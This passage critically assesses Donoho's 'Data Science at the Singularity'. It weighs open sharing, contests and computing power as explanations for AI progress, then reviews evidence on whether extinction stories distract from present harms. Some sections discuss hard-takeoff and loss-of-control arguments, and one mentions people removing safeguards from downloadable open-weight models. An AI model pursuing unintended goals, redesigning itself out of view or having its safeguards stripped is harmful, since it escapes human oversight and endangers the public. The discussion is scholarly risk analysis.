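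Donoho's most personal example is Seurat, one of many competing programs that display measurements of which genes are active in a single cell. When he and a colleague first discussed it, they wondered whether they could trust it. A few meetings later, the colleague came back from a conference and said that no one would take their work seriously unless they used it. Donoho studied the alternatives and concluded that Seurat had spread because it was the easiest to install, came with example data and drew attractive pictures. He compares its spread to the way people forward a joke or a video with one click.

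The story is good evidence that an easy tool can take over a field very quickly, but weaker evidence that the field then makes better discoveries. It involves no contest or score, and Donoho himself says that the program's popularity was "almost divorced from other considerations". A bad method in an easy tool could presumably spread the same way. Donoho's citation for the program leads to a 2010 article about software for microarrays, an older technology for measuring genes. That software seems to be a different program with the same name.

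His account of the COVID-19 vaccines includes no contests either. Virologists published the genetic sequence of the virus in mid-January 2020, and others used shared software to design vaccine candidates within days. Everybody already knew the task, so a formal contest would have added little. The example suggests that the third practice matters most when researchers wouldn't otherwise agree on a goal.

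### Would another technique have done as well?

Donoho's boldest claim is that there would still have been striking progress if deep learning had not broken through in 2012 and nobody had introduced the transformer, the neural-network design behind ChatGPT, in 2017. "The script would be the same, but different stars" would have played the leading parts. A viewer can admire Glenn Close in a film, he writes, and still believe that Meryl Streep might have been very good in the role.

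Donoho gives three reasons. First, companies spent billions on salaries and computers for deep learning, and other techniques would also have improved with that support. Second, researchers made similar progress with other methods in the earlier contests. Third, he cites a 2020 paper by Zarka and colleagues as evidence that a network with a clearer mathematical basis and much lower computing needs could have matched AlexNet's score. If somebody had entered that network in 2012, it might have attracted the investment and imitators instead.

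The last reason supports a weaker claim than the one he needs. A rival technique that could have won in 2012 might have stopped improving in 2014, whereas deep learning went on to master translation and conversation. The people who designed the rival in 2020 also had eight more years of research to learn from. The argument from money has a different problem. If billions of dollars would have made almost any technique succeed, investment deserves a large share of the credit, and the sharing practices cannot be the whole explanation.

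### A singularity in research

Donoho argues that a singularity is under way, but a different one from the one in these stories. He draws on a chart in Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* that shows the time between notable events in history shrinking as the present approaches. If the trend continued, the interval would reach zero, which Donoho takes as the sign of a singularity. He applies the same idea to research, where the human effort needed to repeat a computational result is falling almost to zero. As it falls, so does the time a field needs to adopt a better method. He calls this the "reproducibility singularity" and compares it to superconductivity, in which a material's electrical resistance disappears.

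He adds that a mathematical singularity need not involve an explosion. A function that equals −1 for every negative number and +1 for every positive number has a singularity at zero, where it jumps, but its values never become large. He sees a similar break in machine learning performance between the 2000s and the 2010s, but makes no claim about mass unemployment or extinction.

The test means something different when applied to research. Kurzweil's chart shows the time between new events, while the reproducibility singularity concerns the time it takes to repeat an old one. Donoho thinks faster copying leads to faster invention, and the contests give some support for that, but instant copying would not make invention instant. Kurzweil's chart is also doubtful because, as Michael Feldman pointed out to Donoho, Kurzweil chose which events were notable.

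He is also unclear about when the singularity happens. He proposes in the main discussion that "we are at a singularity", but says in the conclusion that some fields are only approaching it, and predicts that the actual moment will come when programs can routinely work on past research.

Donoho keeps one feature of Kurzweil's Singularity, that people before it cannot imagine what comes after. He thinks people after it may also forget what came before. For example, students in a Stanford computer science course in 2023 read a statistics paper that had helped found the subject they were studying. They were unimpressed, because it analysed a theoretical model and gave them nothing to run or improve.

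### Why automated research would bring only small gains

Once every published result comes with its data and code, a program can take a finished study, replace one method with another and rerun it. Donoho calls this "computation on research artifacts" and expects it to become common. He says a program could improve a model without human help by adding steps before or after the existing ones, such as data cleaning, or by varying settings that the original researchers left alone and keeping the best combination. Tools such as AutoML and Google's Vizier already did some of this in 2023.

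Donoho notes that this is close to I. J. Good's idea of machines that design better machines. He even suggests that the rapid gains of the previous decade may have approximated a hard takeoff, slowed by the human labour still involved. But he flatly denies that such automation will make machines "hyper-intelligent by itself". He says it will bring "incremental bumps to performance" as programs quickly extract the remaining value from each idea that people supply.

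Suppose a program tests 1,000 combinations of settings for an image classifier and reduces its error from 10% to 9%. Testing the same combinations again would not reduce it further. The classifier has improved but the search program has not, so progress stops until a person suggests something new to try. In Good's scenario, by contrast, each machine is better at design than the one before, so it can build a still better successor.

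Donoho borrows the statistician Peter Huber's distinction between strategy and tactics. He predicts that people will choose the strategy, such as the general design of a model, and computers will work out the tactics. This depends on machines being unable to do the strategic part, which he assumes more than he argues for. His reasoning would not apply to a system that could invent useful designs itself.

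### What outsiders see

People inside machine learning can often trace a new result to a dataset, a piece of code and an earlier contest entry, while outsiders see a steady series of surprising products from famous companies. Donoho thinks outsiders reasonably sense some unusual power at work but misidentify its source. GPT-4 and ChatGPT drew attention to OpenAI, but he regards them as evidence of progress across all of natural language processing, where data sharing, code sharing and contests were already well established.

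The mistaken explanation also has better publicity. Big companies gain when the public believes their laboratories are the source of progress, and the doom stories have what he calls "dark charisma". Data science has neither a public relations budget nor a following among science-fiction readers. He gives short labels to the stories he thinks have benefited.

| Label | What it means | Donoho's reply |
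|---|---|---|
| AI Singularity | AI will soon disrupt human affairs | The past decade's change was in how people do research |
| AI Doom | AI will cause terrible destruction | The steps leading to destruction are vague |
| AI Extinction | AI will wipe out humanity | The same reply as to AI Doom |
| Hard Takeoff | AI will suddenly improve exponentially and dominate people | Automated research brings small gains and needs human ideas |
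| AI Hegemony | A few internet companies effectively own AI | Outside researchers will soon overtake each company's advance |
| Brutal Scaling | Huge amounts of data and computing are necessary and sufficient | The gains are too small and the costs too high |

The first label, AI Singularity, refers to a forecast in the table, but in his conclusion he uses it to mean "the moment when AGI is achieved" and points out that this has not happened. Kurzweil and Yudkowsky were both writing about the future, so the absence of AGI in 2023 does not count against them.

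### The case against scaling

Donoho also has to argue against scaling, because it would hardly matter who deserved the credit for past progress if AI companies could reach superhuman intelligence simply by building larger models. He admits that scaling worked in the previous ten years, when the largest models grew by a factor of hundreds of thousands or millions. But he calls it a speculative bet "which paid off by amazing luck", and he does not expect it to keep working.

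Donoho's first objection is that a model's errors fall very slowly as its size or the amount of training data increases. He cites charts from DeepMind's paper on its Chinchilla language model as an example. Such curves often follow a power law, in which error is proportional to the amount of a resource raised to a small negative power. He says the powers are so close to zero that the exchange rate between added resources and reduced error is as bad as any he has seen in empirical science.

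Suppose that a model's error rate is proportional to its training compute raised to the power −0.05, an exponent chosen only for illustration. Ten times the compute would cut errors by about 11%, and a thousand times would cut them by about 29%. A model that made mistakes on 10% of its tasks would still make them on 7.1% after the thousandfold increase, and getting down to 5% would take about a million times the original compute. If the first model cost $100 million to train, the thousandfold version would cost $100 billion at the same price per calculation.

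The calculation shows how expensive each improvement is, but not how useful it is. Cutting errors by 29% might make little difference to a program that suggests films but matter a great deal to one that has to complete fifty steps in a row without a mistake.

The second objection is that nobody will be able to pay for AI training to keep growing as it has. Data centres already use a noticeable share of the world's energy, and Donoho expects rich countries with ageing populations to spend their savings on medicine and nursing. For decades, chips became cheaper and faster, a trend known as Moore's law, and researchers could afford larger computations every year. He says this ended about ten years before he wrote, and that the end of similar gains in the graphics chips used for AI was in sight. He forecasts that training costs cannot rise another hundredfold or thousandfold in the decade after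 2023, as they had in the decade before.

Advocates of scaling have a well-known answer in "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton. As Donoho describes it, Sutton tells researchers to rely on general methods and more computing, and to distrust clever ideas. Donoho replies with the fast Fourier transform, a method from the 1960s for breaking a signal into its frequencies. For *n* data points, the obvious method takes about *n*² steps, while the fast one takes about *n* log *n*. With a million data points, the fast method needs roughly 20 million steps instead of a trillion, which makes it about 50,000 times faster. Computers that doubled in speed every two years would take about thirty years to achieve the same speedup. Donoho adds that people kept buying faster chips partly because ideas like this one had made phones and digital networks useful.

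Donoho's third objection is that AI companies' financial motives make them unreliable sources. If scale is the only way forward, only the richest companies can build advanced AI, and investors who want a share of the future must buy their stock. He also complains that most of these companies had stopped sharing their data and models, so outsiders could not repeat their work or compare it fairly. Politicians and company directors spent a weekend with ChatGPT and came away impressed, but they had no common measure by which to judge it.

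Donoho makes an exception for Meta, which had released its Llama models and other widely used tools. Its chief AI scientist, LeCun, had praised the sharing of code and data before a US Senate committee in September 2023. Donoho believed that open researchers would soon catch up with the secretive companies, and he quotes a leaked memo by an employee of one of them, which said "we have no moat". The belief that scaling works would help companies sell shares whether or not it is true, so their interest in the claim does not make it false.

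### His account of the stories he attacks

Donoho is less careful about the Singularity and extinction stories than about the history of research. He writes that Kurzweil forecast the Singularity for "around 2030", but Kurzweil's date was 2045. Donoho probably confused the Singularity with an earlier step in Kurzweil's forecast. In AI Impacts' reconstruction, Kurzweil expects that in the early 2030s people will produce as much computing power each year as all living human brains possess. Kurzweil says this will not be the Singularity, because it will not expand human intelligence enough.

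His footnote for the pause letter mistakenly cites a report on the extinction statement, which obscures a difference between the letter and the statement. Altman and Hassabis could sign the statement while their companies kept training the kind of models that the letter's signers wanted to stop.

He writes in his abstract that the European Commission announced initiatives "to forestall 'AI Extinction'", but the panel von der Leyen proposed had a much broader purpose (ANSA, 2023).

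These slips don't affect his account of contests and shared code. He makes a more serious mistake about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. He describes it as the worry that AI will surpass people and then "be cruel to us". Most serious writers on the subject fear instead that AI will be indifferent to people, so a reader who knows the worry only from his description will find it much easier to dismiss.

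## Does open sharing explain AI progress better than computing power does?

Open sharing probably sped AI up, but there is no good evidence that it mattered more than computing power. The two grew together, so their effects are hard to separate. Donoho estimates that the world has perhaps 10,000 times as much computing power as when the smartphone era began, and that new ways of organising machine-learning computations added a further thousandfold increase. He treats this growth as the background that made frictionless research possible, but one could as easily treat it as the cause of the progress, with sharing as the background.

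### The replies in the *Harvard Data Science Review*

Some of the journal's sixteen discussions came from people close to the work they were judging. Matan Gavish had written papers with Donoho on making computed results verifiable. His title, "A Familiar, Invisible Engine Is Driving the AI Revolution", expresses agreement with Donoho. Stephen Ruberg had helped run a contest on the statistics of drug trials, and Adam Schuyler had helped run one on reconstructing chemical spectra. Donoho presents both contests as models for other fields.

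Other titles listed in *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity* are more cautious. Lorena Barba called the path to frictionless reproducibility "still under construction", Juliana Freire asked whether the approach can scale beyond machine learning, and Zhiwei Zhu proposed "rethinking" the singularity. Victoria Stodden wrote about limits to knowledge and how to trust "robot researchers". Terrence Sejnowski, who worked on neural networks with Hinton in the 1980s, called data science an ecosystem, which fits badly with the idea of a single cause. Much of Donoho's case depends on whether AI would have advanced as fast with a different technique, a question suggested by Peter Rousseeuw's title, "An Alternate History for Machine Learning?"

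The statistician Andrew Gelman, who had welcomed the main idea on his blog, discusses it in *Hopes and Limitations of Reproducible Statistics and Machine Learning* (2024). He explains that people usually credit modern machine learning to new algorithms, large datasets and fast parallel computing, and that Donoho adds the social conditions in which researchers use all three. Gelman agrees that these conditions helped researchers to make progress, but thinks they also spread "ideas that would have been developed anyway". Sharing explains how quickly such ideas spread, but not why they were developed.

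He also doubts that machine learning practises what Donoho admires. Colleagues in computer science had complained to him that much of the best-known work at their top conferences cannot be reproduced. He blames incentives, since a professor may supervise a dozen young researchers who each need several papers a year, and each paper has to look like a breakthrough. One way to make it look like one is to tune a program to the particular problem and not report the tuning. If this is common, machine learning advanced quickly while falling well short of the standard that supposedly explains its speed.

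Reproducibility may still be worse in other fields. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025), which urges psychologists to adopt Donoho's practices, cites an analysis of shared research materials in which 38% of the code was unusable and only 31% of the analyses reproduced the published results. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), Edward Raff reports that he reproduced 63.5% of the 255 machine-learning papers he tried. He worked without the authors' code, so the figures are not directly comparable and give only a rough idea of the gap between fields that the argument depends on.

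Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who corresponded with Gelman about the article, agreed that frictionless reproducibility was a critical driver, but suggested another. Researchers can often build the measure they are judged on into the quantity that a program minimises during training. A field that can do this will raise its scores quickly, whether or not its members share much. She also wondered how much of the apparent success came from fitting the standard tests too closely. She had just seen a talk with a graph showing that leading models had barely improved in seven or eight years at resisting deliberate attempts to fool them. Her memory of one graph is weak evidence, but most contests in those years did not score that kind of reliability.

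Donoho's *Rejoinder to Discussion of "Data Science at the Singularity"* (2024) stressed the social and community side of data science, according to a reader who commented on Gelman's blog. The reader liked the goal but found the article naive, because laws protect medical and educational data and companies keep their code secret when they expect to gain more that way than by sharing it. The reader added that even the contests had become less open. On Kaggle, a website that hosts them, some datasets labelled the variables only Var1 to Var400, so contestants could improve a score without knowing what they were predicting from. Donoho had acknowledged such obstacles, but the reader thought he just trusted the advantages of sharing to overcome them.

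### Why the contests worked

The best-supported part of Donoho's case is that contests find real improvements. Organisers divide a dataset into a training set, which contestants may use however they like, and a test set, which decides the ranking. It was not obvious in advance that this would work, because contestants submit entries repeatedly and some will do well by luck. If 1,000 people guess at random on a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the best of them will probably get about 55% right, but a field that adopted the winner's method would be no better off.

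Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) looked for this effect in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions. Kaggle holds back a second test set and uses it only once, to decide the final ranking. If contestants had merely adapted to the first test set, their scores should have fallen on the second. The researchers found little sign of this. Benjamin Recht, who worked on that study and wrote one of the journal's discussions, also worked with other colleagues to build a new test set for ImageNet, the photograph-sorting contest. Programs scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs, but their ranking barely changed, and the programs that had improved most on the old test also improved most on the new one.

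Olawale Salaudeen and Moritz Hardt went further with ImageNot, a dataset as large as ImageNet but with different categories and noisier pictures. They trained the best-known model designs of the deep learning era on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. This supports Donoho's view that the general practice mattered more than the particular contest, though it doesn't show that any other technique would have improved as quickly as deep learning.

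The ranking of methods is less stable when the task changes. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Houlsby, Metzler and colleagues, 2021) shows that just choosing different tasks can considerably change how methods rank against each other. A method can therefore gain a reputation partly because it suits the tests that happen to be popular.

Why the practice works is still not well understood. Recht (2025), in *Metascience of Pull Requests*, compares it to distributed optimisation, in which many computers search for a better solution at once and share what they find. He complains that people around machine learning would rather invent statistical tests than find out why competitive testing has been so successful. Hardt's book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) sets out to explain why benchmarks, the standard tests used in such contests, worked despite their flaws, and why they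 are now in a crisis. Hardt takes seriously the usual complaints that fixed tests narrow research, reward gaming, and are subject to Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure becomes less reliable once people compete on it.

Part of the crisis comes from the way companies build language models. In the ImageNet contest, everybody trained on the same photographs, so a better score usually meant a better method. Each AI company now gathers its own training text from the web and elsewhere. A higher score may come from a better idea, more computing, better data, or test questions that slipped into the training text, and outsiders can't tell which because they can't see the data. Such contests still rank products, but they no longer show a whole community what works, which is the use Donoho values most.

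The contests may also have encouraged the scaling he dislikes. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, interviewed AI researchers and analysed publications to explain how the field came to concentrate on ever-larger deep learning models. They trace this to a change in what researchers counted as scientific progress, which came to centre on benchmarks. They argue that this focus brought great achievements but held back work on explainability, ethical harms and energy use. A ranking based only on accuracy doesn't reward efficiency, so if larger models score higher, contestants build larger models. On this account, contests and computing power are compatible explanations, because the contests gave researchers a reason to buy more computing power.

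### Dividing progress between computing and methods

Economists divide a country's growth between extra machines, extra workers and a remainder they attribute to technology. AI researchers similarly divide progress between extra computing power and better methods, and they measure the methods by how much less computation a newer one needs to reach the same result. If a model from 2020 needed 100 units of training compute to predict text with a certain accuracy and a model from 2022 needs 10, methods have become ten times more efficient. A developer's "effective compute" is the compute it actually uses multiplied by this gain in efficiency.

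The best-known study is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, mostly at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. They collected more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted an equation in which a model's errors depend on its size, the amount of training text and the year, using the year as a stand-in for better methods. They found that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy had halved about every eight months (plausible range five to fourteen), but that growth in compute had contributed more to the improvement than better methods had.

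Whether computing contributed more than better methods depends on where in that range the true figure lies. If developers quadruple their training compute every year, they add two doublings a year. Methods that halve the compute needed for the same performance every eight months add another one and a half, so computing supplies 57% of the growth in effective compute. If the halving takes fourteen months, computing supplies 70%, and if it takes five months, 45%. Ho and colleagues used a more elaborate calculation based on the models' accuracy and attributed between 60% and 95% of the gains to computing.

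*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, examines which innovations made AI methods more efficient. An earlier estimate put the gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. The researchers removed important innovations from small models and measured how much efficiency fell. Those innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and others, estimated from published results, added less than another tenfold. Most of the remaining gain came from replacing LSTMs, older networks that read text one word at a time, with the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT. The transformer's advantage is small in small models and grows with the amount of compute. Once the researchers allowed for this, they could explain a gain of nearly 7,000-fold.

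A hypothetical example shows why the advantage grows. The old method's error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, the new method's error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.06, and the two errors are equal at one unit of compute. When the new method uses 100,000 units, the old one needs ten times as much compute to match it. When the new method uses 10 billion units, the old one needs a hundred times as much. The invention is the same in both cases. Nobody can say how much of the hundredfold gain comes from the invention and how much from the computers, because neither would have produced it alone.

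This finding poses a problem for Donoho's belief that other methods could have driven the same progress. A rival to the transformer might have matched it in small models, then fallen further behind every year as developers bought more computers. Researchers have since built other designs, such as Mamba, that compete with transformers at modest sizes, so the transformer may not have been the only design that could have filled its role. But these designs came years later and drew on what people had learned from transformers.

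Epoch's later estimates do not settle the division between methods and compute either. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from December 2025, places models on one scale using many different tests, where the earlier study had used only predictions of text. It found that methods had improved somewhat faster than earlier work suggested, though broadly in line with it, and the plausible ranges were again wide. All such studies attribute to "methods" whatever improvement is not explained by more training compute, from a new design to cleaner text. That calculation requires compute figures that developers of recent models often do not disclose.

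### Where sharing would be hidden

None of these studies includes a term for sharing, but this does not show that sharing was unimportant, because they measure what changed and not the conditions that allowed it to change. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, with code, and OpenAI used it the following year in its first GPT model. The studies count the transformer as progress in methods. Donoho would say that it became progress only because Google gave the design away. Similarly, an economist who attributes part of a country's growth to technology has not ruled out that the technology appeared because of the country's schools or patent law.

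Open sharing may even account for some of the growth in computing power. Companies began to spend heavily on neural networks after AlexNet won a public contest that used public data. A company that had obtained the same result in private would have had more trouble convincing its rivals' investors. Cheap computing also makes shared code more useful, because more people can repeat an experiment.

To measure the effect of sharing, researchers would need to compare fields or periods with similar computing power but different sharing habits. Donoho's history offers a few rough comparisons, which suggest that sharing alone is not enough. In the late 1950s, a generation before formal contests, the engineer Bill Highleyman gathered data and passed it to others, some of whom were in effect competing. No revolution followed, though sharing code was hardly practical at the time. By Donoho's account,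 the protein-folding contest CASP had rigorously followed all three practices for decades before DeepMind's new methods and computing power brought a leap in performance. DeepMind trained its program on a public archive of protein structures that biologists had built over half a century, and computing could not have replaced that archive. Each resource was probably worth much more in combination with the others.

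### What has happened since 2023

The leading AI companies have since begun to share less, which is the nearest thing to an experiment on whether progress depends on open sharing. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, training data, training compute and training method, citing competition and safety. Its GPT-3 paper had described most of these three years earlier. Developers' average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly assessment by academics at Stanford and elsewhere, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although some of the questions had also changed. Companies at the front of the field have partly reversed the move to frictionless research, which Donoho called "a one-way transition".

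If open sharing were the main source of progress, one would expect the secretive companies to slow down or lose their lead, but they kept improving their models quickly. This counts against Donoho, though less than it first appears, because a company can keep its secrets from the public and still remove friction among its own staff. Thousands of employees can use the same data, run one another's code and watch the same internal rankings. They can also read everything that outsiders publish while sharing little in return. Both points fit Donoho's theory of how research speeds up, but they fit much less well with his hope that the benefits would go to "the little guy".

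A Google engineer wrote the memo he quotes in support of that hope, and the research firm SemiAnalysis published it in May 2023. Its full heading was "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI". Two months earlier, the weights of Meta's Llama model had leaked, and within weeks hobbyists had adapted it to follow instructions, run on laptops and answer in a style close to ChatGPT's. The engineer argued that volunteers were doing for $100 what Google struggled to do for $10 million, and that people would not pay for a restricted model if free ones were nearly as good.

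The volunteers could work so cheaply because Meta had already paid to train the model, and adapting a trained model costs a tiny fraction of what training one does. The memo was right that companies cannot protect their methods for long, but it did not show that outsiders could produce the next Llama without a company's computers.

Later events supported the memo more than many people expected. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and kept the training method secret. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which scored about as well on many tests, and published the model's weights and a paper describing how it was trained. Other groups soon reproduced parts of the work. Epoch estimated in late 2024 that the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, were about a year behind the best closed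 ones. In May 2026 it put the lag at about four months.

A lag of four months seems to support Donoho's case that a few companies don't own AI. But he predicted that others would soon surpass each laboratory's achievement, not just catch up with its earlier models. The open-weight models also come mainly from well-funded companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta, not from the global community of tinkerers he described. Recht points out that even people who adapt these models can learn only so much from them, because they don't know what text the models were trained on. The models meet only half of Donoho's conditions, since others can use and modify them but can't repeat the experiments that produced them.

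His forecast that training costs could not grow another hundredfold or thousandfold in the decade after 2023 is doing worse, although it has years to run. By Epoch's estimates, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, roughly 25 times as many. Costs rose more slowly than operations because chips improved. Epoch researchers found that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown about 2.4-fold a year from 2016. At that rate, costs would reach a hundred times their 2023 level early in 2029 and a thousand times in the second half of 2031, so his forecast will hold only if growth slows sharply.

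He expected it to slow because ageing rich countries would rather spend their savings on health care, but that reasoning has not held up so far. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta have kept raising their capital spending, much of it for AI, to hundreds of billions of dollars a year. That money also pays for the computers that answer users' questions, so the rise in spending overstates the growth in training. Investors have been willing to pay for three years, though they could still decide that they have spent too much.

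Donoho also wrote that the end of improvement in graphics chips was "already in sight". He cites a forecast by Epoch that the existing type of chip would reach its limits between 2027 and 2035, so it is too early to judge his prediction.

One later development supports Donoho's doubts about size. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a much larger model than GPT-4, and many users found the improvement modest for its price. GPT-5, which followed in August, was better at most difficult tasks, yet Epoch later estimated that it had probably taken less compute to train than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had gained more from training models to reason than from making them bigger. This is consistent with Donoho's view of how much ideas matter, though reasoning models also use a lot of computing power each time they answer, and AI companies kept buying more computers to run and train them.

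### Explaining progress is not the same as assessing danger

If Donoho is entirely right about the past, then nothing mysterious had emerged inside the machines, and readers who took the speed of progress as a sign of a hidden power were mistaken. That would not show that the resulting machines are safe. In January 1939 two German chemists published evidence that uranium atoms could split, and physicists in several countries repeated the finding within weeks, using equipment they already had. Open publication explains very well why fission research moved so fast that year, but no one could have used that explanation to predict whether a bomb would work.

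The main argument that people could lose control of AI assumes that systems will become more capable than people at important tasks and will pursue goals their makers did not intend. Neither assumption requires a mysterious power, and the argument is the same whether such systems come from contests, larger data centres or both. To reject it, a critic has to show that systems will not become that capable, that engineers can reliably give them the intended goals, or that people could stop a system that went wrong.

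His explanation makes the danger harder to manage in one respect. If progress depends mainly on enormous training runs, governments can find the few companies with the specialised chips and data centres to carry them out, so Yudkowsky's proposed worldwide ban on such runs at least had identifiable targets. No government could easily stop progress that depends on ideas thousands of researchers exchange freely. Misuse is also harder to prevent because open-weight models lag closed ones by only a short time. When a closed model becomes able to help someone make a weapon, its owner can add safeguards and monitor users. A few months later, a downloadable model may have the same ability, and anyone with the weights can try to remove its safeguards.

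Donoho can reply that he was answering people who pointed to ten years of astonishing results and concluded that a Singularity was close, not trying to prove that AI was safe. If those results needed thousands of researchers, public datasets and a constant supply of human ideas, then the record contains no example of a machine improving itself, and extrapolating from it does not predict one. When many people contribute small improvements, each with a score that anyone can check, people also have a fair chance of seeing a dangerous ability coming. They would have less warning of a hard takeoff in which one machine redesigned itself in private.

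This is a serious argument for expecting gradual change, and the best one his paper offers about danger. But it relies on outsiders being able to follow the work. They now see less of what happens in the laboratories that train the most capable models than they did when he was writing.

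## Did extinction stories draw attention away from present harms?

Donoho complained that the stories of 2023 gave readers the wrong explanation for AI's progress. AI ethics researchers had a different complaint, known as the distraction hypothesis, that stories about human extinction drew attention away from people AI was already hurting. The best experiments suggest that people who read extinction headlines don't become less worried about present harms. It is much less clear whether the stories changed what editors printed or what governments worked on.

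### The critics' case

The pause letter of March 2023 cited a well-known 2021 paper, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major. "Stochastic parrots" is a nickname for language models, which the four researchers think string words together without understanding them. All four rejected the letter. Mitchell told Reuters, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

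The four researchers published their full reply through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru had founded. "It is dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse", they wrote (DAIR, 2023). They blamed longtermism, the view that improving the far future is among the most important moral tasks, and accused the letter's organisers of ignoring the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. The accusation was partly unfair, because the letter had asked about propaganda and recommended watermarks for synthetic media, which the four also supported. But the letter did not mention the people who label data for AI companies.

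When Hinton left Google in May, Meredith Whittaker objected to the attention he received. She said in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’* that talk of conscious machines was "distracting us from what's real on the ground and much harder to solve". Hinton had told CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Whittaker replied that the harms were existential for the people who suffered them, including Black people, women, disabled people and workers in insecure jobs.

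In June, Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit AI systems, said that the science-fiction narrative "distracts us from those tractable areas that we could start working on today". The same month, an editorial in the journal *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editorial, which Price (2024) quotes in *Big bang, low bar*, compared the extinction warnings to a magician's sleight of hand.

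Bender later wrote an essay with the sociologist Alex Hanna, Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, which contains one of the fullest lists of the harms these critics meant:

- wrongful arrests and expanding surveillance
- discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care
- defamation and deepfake pornography
- software that manages workers and cheats them of wages
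- the use of artists' and writers' work as training data without payment
- badly paid and often traumatic work for the people who label that data

The last of these is well documented. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) points to contractors in Kenya who did such work for OpenAI. *TIME* had reported in January 2023 that they took home less than $2 an hour for reading descriptions of child abuse, murder and torture so that a filter could learn to recognise such text. Two months later, the magazine published Yudkowsky's call to shut AI down.

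Some company executives also used the distraction argument. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, who said that current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions.

Those who had warned of extinction replied that people could discuss both extinction and present harms. Dan Hendrycks, who organised the extinction statement, said in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* that it would be reckless to work only on present harms and equally reckless to ignore them. Brauner and Chan (2023) made the same case in their *TIME* article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. Neither reply settles whether people attend to both.

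### Three versions of the claim

Critics often treated separate claims as one. In the Popular Science article, Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute argued that talk of hypothetical risks distracts both the public and regulators from "the concrete harms of AI today". But the public, regulators and editors could each react differently to the same story.

| What extinction stories are supposed to reduce | Who would have to change | Evidence that would count |
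|---|---|---|
| Public concern about present harms | Readers and viewers | Experiments and repeated polls |
| News space for present harms | Editors and reporters | Counts of coverage, compared with what outlets would otherwise have printed |
| Laws and money aimed at present harms | Legislators, officials and funders | Bills, budgets and grants, with the same comparison |

For example, newspapers might stop reporting on biased software while their readers still worried about it. Or readers and reporters might both care about bias while a minister spent all the available money on superintelligence.

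### What extinction headlines do to readers

The strongest test of the claim about public concern is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

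Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about harms that AI causes now, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi started with real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' reading would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

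Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. They judged how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were among people who had read the extinction headlines. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so without the correction three or four would probably have looked significant by chance.

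| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28* | not reported | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | not reported | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

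The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. They didn't make people think it was less capable of causing present harms, and in the first study they made people think it was more so. In Study 3, people considered present harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

One result in Study 2 does suggest distraction. People who had read about extinction expected present harms to have a smaller impact, though the result just missed the usual threshold for significance. The drop of 0.42 points is not trivial, since on a scale of the same length in Study 3, the headlines raised belief in AI's capability for catastrophe by only 0.31. But the drop did not appear again in Study 3, which had more participants and asked each to rate more statements. Hoes and Gilardi write that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction, which is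 more accurate than the flat denial in their title.

Participants could also rate every risk highly, whereas the distraction hypothesis is about what happens when attention is limited. A harder test would make them choose, for example by dividing a fixed budget between preventing wrongful arrests and preventing extinction. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank the risks, but their main results come from the separate ratings.

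### One reading on one day

The participants read five headlines and answered questions soon afterwards, whereas a newspaper reader in 2023 might have seen extinction stories every week for months. Repetition could have effects that one reading does not, such as making people tired of the whole subject. By 2024 most participants, including most of the control group, had presumably already heard the extinction claim.

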